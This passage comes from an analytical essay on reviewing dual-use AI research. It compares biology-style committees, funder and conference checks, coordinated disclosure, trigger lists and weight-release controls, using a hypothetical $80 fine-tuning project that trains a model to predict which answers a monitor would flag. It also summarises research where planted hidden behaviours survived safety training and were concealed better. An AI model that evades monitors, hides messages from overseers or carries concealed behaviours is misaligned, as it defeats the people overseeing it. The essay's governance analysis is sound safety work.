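Removing a model can still protect people who would otherwise download it by accident. A company looking for a customer-service model will probably choose one from a well-known site rather than search file-sharing networks. Gating and takedowns are therefore worth using for altered models, even though they do little to stop someone determined to misuse one or to keep a published recipe from spreading.

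### Rented processors and fine-tuning services

Somebody without a suitable processor can rent one. The rental company knows who is paying, which processors they are using and for how long, but usually not what they are training. A customer who rents two A100s for four hours could be improving a model's self-knowledge or sharpening photographs. To tell the difference, the company would have to inspect its customers' files, which hospitals and banks would have good reason to refuse.

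President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A $15 run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have been far too small to report, and the rules wouldn't have applied to an American student anyway.

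A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has much more control. The customer sends training examples, and the company trains the model on its own machines and usually keeps the weights. It can read the examples, refuse the job or switch off the fine-tuned model. When OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen their training data for unsafe material. These checks are imperfect, and NTIA lists fine-tuning through such services as one way to get around a closed model's safeguards.

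Screening suits training data that is visibly harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon. It would have found nothing in the self-knowledge experiment, because the data consisted of trivia questions and the new ability came from how Park and colleagues scored the answers. A standard service that accepts only examples couldn't run their evolution strategy anyway. The service could test each finished model for a few worrying abilities, which would be more useful than reading the data, but customers could avoid the test by downloading an open model and training it themselves.

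### US policy on open weights since 2024

The 2023 executive order also directed the Commerce Department to examine whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The department's NTIA received 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024. It judged models by marginal risk and concluded that the evidence didn't justify restrictions at that time but didn't rule them out in the future.

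NTIA recommended monitoring instead. The government would collect evidence about models' abilities and risks, decide in advance what level of risk should prompt action, and restrict access or take other measures if a model reached that level. It would also track how long open models took to match the leading closed ones, since a closed model can give early warning of what people will soon be able to download. NTIA acknowledged, however, that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after somebody had released a dangerous model.

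The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required at least tens of billions of parameters, so it excluded Qwen2.5 1.5B. The definition did include models that people could easily modify to gain a dangerous ability, so officials had considered fine-tuning, but only of large models.

After the order was revoked, federal policy shifted towards encouraging open models. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules aimed at open-weight models in July 2025, only voluntary guidance on managing risk. The White House's AI Action Plan, published the same month, encouraged developers to release open models but left the decision to them. VandeHei reported that by 2026 the government was privately examining a few companies' unreleased models. Neither these checks nor the new policy on biology research, which mostly exempts computer work, lets officials see what a student does with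 a model that is already public.

### Openness in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers make a model more open as they show that it is safe to do so, a middle course between releasing it to everyone and keeping it closed. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds and publish their testing methods. Developers could present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated standard. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards eventually, but expect them to develop too slowly to keep up with AI.

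Their main reason is that companies currently reach opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Within weeks, DeepSeek released an updated open model, R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't match Anthropic's tests for weapons risk, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. The comparison still fairly illustrates the problem, because there was no common test for comparing the two models' weapons risk.

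The proposal focuses on advanced models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and they argue against applying the same rules to all of them. A model as small as Qwen2.5 1.5B would presumably qualify for full openness, and the proposal wouldn't require anyone who later fine-tuned it to seek approval.

Tiers could still reduce the risk from later fine-tuning if testers fine-tuned models themselves before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, training the model to be as dangerous as possible. A safety institute could add a much cheaper test. It would use a few GPU-hours to strengthen the model's ability to recognise tests or hide messages, then measure how much the ability improved. If a small run produced a large increase, the developer could give the weights only to vetted researchers until somebody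 had built a working detector. The responsibility would then fall on a company that has money and staff and can still change its release plans. But this would work only for future models, since a model that is already public can't be moved to a stricter tier.

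## The review models compared on one experiment

AI laws and hosting sites can do little about a small training run, so any check would have to come from some form of review. Suppose a doctoral student and a friend who works as a software engineer want to make an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters better at predicting its own answers. They have no grant and plan to rent two processors for a weekend, then post a paper, the training code and the altered weights.

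The plan is realistic. Park and colleagues' run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 7.6 GPU-hours. If the time grows in proportion to parameter count, the team needs about 40 GPU-hours, or $80 at $2 an hour. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same study improved from 0.64 to 0.94 on d′, so the team can expect a moderate gain.

Another team with the same model and budget might want to teach the model to predict which of its answers a monitor would flag. A good review would approve the self-prediction project quickly and examine the monitor project closely.

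### Five reviews of a weekend's work

A review modeled on the life sciences would begin with a form on which the student states whether the project might strengthen a listed ability, much as federally funded biologists must now do for dangerous changes to pathogens. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal for biology, would add standard screening questions to the ethics and biosafety forms that researchers already fill in. It would also streamline review of low-risk projects and have a national panel advise on difficult ones.

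With a system like this for AI, a university committee could probably clear the self-prediction project within days. The monitor project would go to the panel. Its training needs 40 GPU-hours, or about 20 hours on two processors. If the panel took the 90 days that the new American biology board aims for, the team would wait more than 100 times as long as the training takes. The benefit is that the panel could still change the experiment, for example by asking the team to use a weaker model. But the engineer could also run the experiment at home, where the university's rules don't apply.

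A funder can require teams to answer the same questions to get funding, as Stanford does. That requirement wouldn't cover this experiment, because the team can find $80 without help. Funders could reach more small projects by attaching the requirement to free computing time, though the student might choose to pay the $80 to avoid the paperwork.

By the time conference reviewers saw the paper, the code and weights would probably already be online. The reviewers would also depend on what the team chose to tell them. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to check whether research is reproducible, marks the question on safeguards as not applicable because its method and dataset "do not have a risk of misuse". That is probably true, but the monitor team could give the same answer about its own experiment.

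A laboratory's own review could be much faster, because the reviewers work in the same place as the researchers. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up risk review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Researchers would fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a result or sharing a model. The company would keep sensitive findings in a private repository that records the date of each one. A dated record could also help our two researchers, because they could later prove that they had the result first and would have less reason to rush. But they don't belong to a laboratory with a review board, so they would have to persuade one to look at their work.

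Coordinated disclosure depends even more on the team's judgement, because it begins only when the team decides a result is worrying enough to report. The self-prediction team would probably have nothing to report. The monitor team could give detector builders 30 days with the model before publishing, which would be more useful to them than a conference review months later.

| Review | What triggers it | Who decides | Time | What it could change | How the team could avoid it |
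|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-sciences style | A listed ability in the research plan | University committee, then a national panel | Days if streamlined; about 90 days for the panel | The experiment and everything published from it | Work outside the university, or describe the aim differently |
| Condition of funding | A grant or free computing time | The funder's panel | Part of the wait for the grant | The plan, before the money arrives | Pay the $80 themselves |
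| Conference check | Submission of a paper | Reviewers, and ethics reviewers if somebody flags it | Usually a few months | The text, and whether the conference accepts it | Post the work online and never submit it |
| Laboratory's own review | The laboratory's policy | Colleagues in safety and security | Hours to weeks | The experiment, if the policy covers it, and what the laboratory releases | Work on their own |
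| Coordinated disclosure | The team's own concern about the result | The team, with advice from those it warns | About 30 days for a small model | The order and timing of publication | Publish at once |

### How far the biological comparison holds

Biologists can define many dangerous outcomes before an experiment begins. Anyone can see when a virus has spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages, although specialists disagree about borderline cases. AI researchers can define some outcomes about as well. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) uses a behavioural definition of deception, under which a system deceives someone if it intentionally gets them to accept a false statement and doesn't itself act as though the statement were true. Researchers can test for this by changing the system's inputs and watching whether its behaviour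 changes.

Self-prediction is harder to classify because it does no harm by itself. The team could set a target for d′ in advance, but nobody knows what score would help a model evade a monitor, or whether any score would.

The comparison is weaker for physical bottlenecks. Biologists need samples or DNA and usually a laboratory, so a supplier or safety officer has a chance to notice. Even AI models of biology need specialised data, which is also a bottleneck. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) discusses Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Fine-tuning it on human viruses improved its predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous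 new data before AI developers can obtain them. The self-prediction team needs no such data, because the model's own answers provide the training signal.

Accidents also differ, because an escaped pathogen reproduces and one mistake can harm people who have never heard of the experiment. The altered model stays on a disk until somebody copies or runs it, so AI researchers have much less need for the equivalent of a secure laboratory. A model that could copy itself between computers would be more like a pathogen, but self-prediction doesn't give a model that ability. The two fields are more alike after publication, because nobody can take back instructions for making a virus or a file that others have downloaded.

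Repeating the work is far easier in AI than in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about one novice in twenty completed the central laboratory tasks in eight weeks, with or without help from AI. Somebody with modest programming skills could probably run the fine-tuning code in a weekend. AI agents may soon make even those skills unnecessary. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that break a research goal into tasks, write and run the software, find their own errors and change the plan.

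*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that such automation makes the dual-use problem "fundamentally asymmetric". It suggests giving people controlled access to AI systems that do science, and cutting off anyone who shows dangerous intent. That could work for a model on a company's servers, but nobody can cut off access to a copy someone has downloaded. Reviewers therefore have more reason to worry about a published recipe in AI than in biology, and less chance of containing it.

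Defence probably depends more on risky experiments in AI than in biology. The experts GAO interviewed about biology split evenly on whether such work had helped produce vaccines or treatments, whereas AI researchers often need altered models to test their safeguards. Starace and colleagues cite an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in language models and then applied standard safety training methods. The behaviours survived, and one of the methods taught the models to conceal them better. Developers who trusted those methods needed to know this. But the argument supports building the altered model, not releasing it to everyone, and it is weaker for the self-prediction project, which doesn't test a safeguard.

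The questions that biology reviewers ask at the planning stage are worth borrowing, because a plan is still easy to change then and the people who wrote it know which ability they want to strengthen. Biology's controls on laboratories and materials would apply to very little in a fine-tuning experiment.

### Three proposals for AI research

Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis made the first detailed attempt to apply the biological rules to language models. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, they rewrote each of the seven outcomes that define dual-use research of concern. For example, one biological outcome is a change in the hosts a pathogen can infect, which they turned into a concern that cheap models let a wider range of people misuse them. Another outcome, helping a pathogen avoid detection, became a concern about digital systems whose behaviour nobody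 can predict or detect.

The monitor project fits that last category well. But the rewritten categories are so broad that nearly any powerful language model fits several, so the self-prediction team would learn little from the list. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's recommendations mainly concern the developers of large models. They include standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers who look for unintended harm, and hidden watermarks in a model's text. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mention a model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge only in passing, while discussing the quality of training data.

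Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge weaknesses in their approach. Under American guidance, biologists were supposed to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen categories of damage, which was hard in practice. The two also conclude that any such framework would lack "teeth", because companies that build language models mostly don't depend on public money. They name no enforcer, and suggest that voluntary commitments or an industry body might be enough. For them, much of the value is symbolic, since the label would show that politicians take the technology seriously. That may be true, but a symbolic label won't help a university decide which of our two projects to examine.

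In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) proposes that researchers assess possible misuse at the start of a project, because AI is hard to govern. They would use checklists and pre-registration, which means recording the plan before the experiment begins. Research ethics committees would then evaluate the risks, as they do in medicine. Pre-registration would suit a small team because it might take an hour and would leave a dated statement of which ability the team meant to strengthen.

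Enforcement would fall to the committees and to researchers themselves. But the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, points out that these committees have traditionally reviewed only research on human subjects, so the self-prediction project would be exempt. Brenneis calls for review processes tailored to AI, so the proposal assumes that universities will expand what the committees review.

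German institutions have a more suitable body, a committee for the ethics of security-relevant research. *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*, by Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan and colleagues including Brenneis, advises these committees. Such a committee could ask the student about the monitor project even if the project has no human subjects, but it would have no authority over the engineer.

The most detailed procedure comes from Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Researchers would publish by default and would need a committee's approval to withhold anything. The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. They have to answer five questions in writing:

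1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is the harm, and how large would it be?
3. Could editing the material or limiting access to it reduce the risk?
4. Which of four levels of disclosure should apply? The levels are public, public with parts removed, shared with vetted outsiders, and delayed.
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee reconsider?

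The members sign a public log entry with the kind of material they withheld and the date for re-evaluation. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad or that the committee wasn't independent enough. A second committee then decides, and at least half of its members must be new. Outsiders can't check how often companies like Anthropic or Apollo Research withhold a harmless result, and a log like this would largely solve that problem.

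But Navaie designed the procedure to stop researchers from hiding evidence behind a claim of danger, so a team that plans to publish everything never meets the committee. Navaie's rules would even push the self-prediction team towards sharing its recipe, because researchers who report an ordinary experimental result must supply whatever others need to repeat it. The committee would be much more useful for risky fine-tuning if it also met whenever a project set out to strengthen a listed ability.

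Navaie discusses enforcement in more detail than the other two proposals. A laboratory that adopted the rules alone would take on a burden that its competitors did not, so Navaie proposes that outside bodies enforce them. Conferences could reject papers that make important safety claims without the required evidence. Funders could spend 5–10% of their safety budgets on attempts to refute prominent results. Regulators could write the rules into codes of practice or into the terms on which governments buy AI. None of these measures would affect somebody who posts code on a personal website. The procedure is also untested. Two people who scored the same three papers against Navaie's standards agreed on 83% of the scores, which suggests the standards are usable but doesn't show how a committee would handle a hard case.

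### The case for mandatory review

The best argument for making review compulsory is that researchers often see a danger in their own work and do nothing about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that hack. The authors acknowledged possible misuse in 57% of the papers but reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. In 48% of the 31 papers where they acknowledged the danger, they didn't offer even general advice to defenders. Hacking is a more obviously dangerous subject than self-prediction, so these authors had more reason than most to take precautions.

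Competition makes voluntary caution harder. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, who write about military uses of AI, argue that a careful institution loses money and influence to a less careful one. They want committees with the power to veto certain uses. To illustrate the problem, they suppose that n people or organisations share responsibility for a decision, and that each extra one coordinates with the rest with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is then

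ρ = αⁿ⁻¹ / n

With six participants and α = 0.95, ρ is 0.95⁵/6, or about 13%. Sahoo and colleagues set ρ to 100% for the case with a veto, so their model restates their argument without testing it. Their point about competition is plausible without the model.

Critics of compulsory review can reply that it would mostly flag harmless projects. Suppose researchers submit 5,000 small fine-tuning projects a year and five are dangerous. If reviewers flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the others, they will flag about 250 harmless projects and four or five dangerous ones. Anyone who intends to do harm will not submit a project.

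Supporters reasonably reply to the last point that a method usually spreads because a competent group works out the settings and publishes clean code, and most such groups belong to a university or company that could require review. Malicious users often copy that work later. Institutions could also reduce the burden of review by clearing most projects on a one-page form. The system would then depend on the form's questions, so even compulsory review needs a good list of what to look for.

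### The case for a narrow list of triggers

A short list of dangerous capabilities would not affect most researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues take this approach to biological data, placing the vast majority in a tier with no restrictions and reserving the strictest of their five tiers for data on enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues similarly want evaluators of biological AI to start with the abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A list for fine-tuning might include hiding messages from overseers and predicting what a monitor will flag. The self-prediction team would find nothing on it that applied and could continue without delay, while the monitor team would have to ask before continuing.

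Starace and colleagues developed a version for research on deception. They define four levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and classify a project by what its result could do, whatever the researchers intend. Reviewers score a project from 1 to 4 on each of five criteria, such as the severity of possible harm and whether anyone could undo it. The highest score sets the level. From level 3 up, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception as they create it. At level 4, they must also notify a regulator or government, pass an outside security audit and leave critical details out of the paper.

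The self-prediction project falls outside this scheme because the model doesn't deceive anyone. A system that its makers optimise to avoid detection belongs at level 4. Those results seem right, but others are debatable. Starace and colleagues put Hubinger's experiment with hidden behaviours at level 3 and a study of models that used misleading but literally accurate language about legislation at level 4. It isn't obvious that the second study is more dangerous, or that a regulator needs to hear about it.

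A list also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of. The plan for the mousepox experiment, which accidentally made the virus more lethal, would have passed a review based on many such lists. Self-prediction could be a similar case if it becomes the missing part of a more dangerous ability.

The best reply is to add a trigger that depends on the result, as NIH did with EcoHealth's hybrid viruses. A few short tests of the finished model would add little to the cost of an $80 project, and they would catch a model that had accidentally become good at predicting monitors. They wouldn't catch an ability nobody had written a test for, so the list of tests would need regular revision.

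### The case for control only at the release of weights

Some would leave experiments and papers alone and control only the altered model. Their main reason is that the model can't deceive anyone else's overseers while it stays on the team's own computer, so the harm starts when others use it. Sahoo and colleagues make a similar distinction for military AI, with a veto that covers the transfer and deployment of a system but not inquiry or publication. Wasil and colleagues add that a team can publish something later but can't take it back, which favours waiting when nobody knows the risk. Controlling only the model also leaves researchers free to find out whether a method works, which a review before the experiment might prevent.

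For an $80 project, however, withholding the model does little to limit access if the team posts the code, because anyone can use it to reproduce the model within days. The people most willing to do this may include those the team is most worried about.

Defenders of this position can answer that withholding the weights still protects people who would have downloaded the model without knowing what it could do. It also works better for expensive projects. Shenoy and colleagues had to fine-tune hundreds of models before they could train their add-on for auditing, and anyone who downloads the finished add-on avoids that work. For cheap projects, supporters could treat the code as part of the release and withhold both. That would close the gap left by publishing the code, but it would also extend the control to publication, which they had wanted to avoid.

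### The case for no special review

On present evidence, the self-prediction project would add very little risk. On most measures, models predict their own behavior only slightly better after training, several groups have published similar methods, and nobody has shown that the ability helps a model escape a monitor. Any review would take time and effort and would probably end in approval.

Secrecy could also weaken a field that already checks its results too rarely. Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is small and only Navaie scored it, but the result is consistent with a shortage of checking. If the self-prediction team publishes its code and weights, a sceptic can find out in a weekend whether the model has learned about itself or only to sound less confident.

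This position is flawed because it would also let the monitor project through. Each new method may add little to the last one, and nobody would be responsible for noticing when the methods together had become dangerous. By the time researchers saw a recipe dangerous enough to make them agree that they needed a review, it would already be public.

Opponents of review can reply that public tests would give enough warning. Evaluators could try low-cost fine-tuning on each new open model and call for a review when the scores approached a level agreed in advance. That would work if the abilities improved gradually, as self-prediction has so far, but not if a single paper produced a large jump, because there would be no committee yet to review it.
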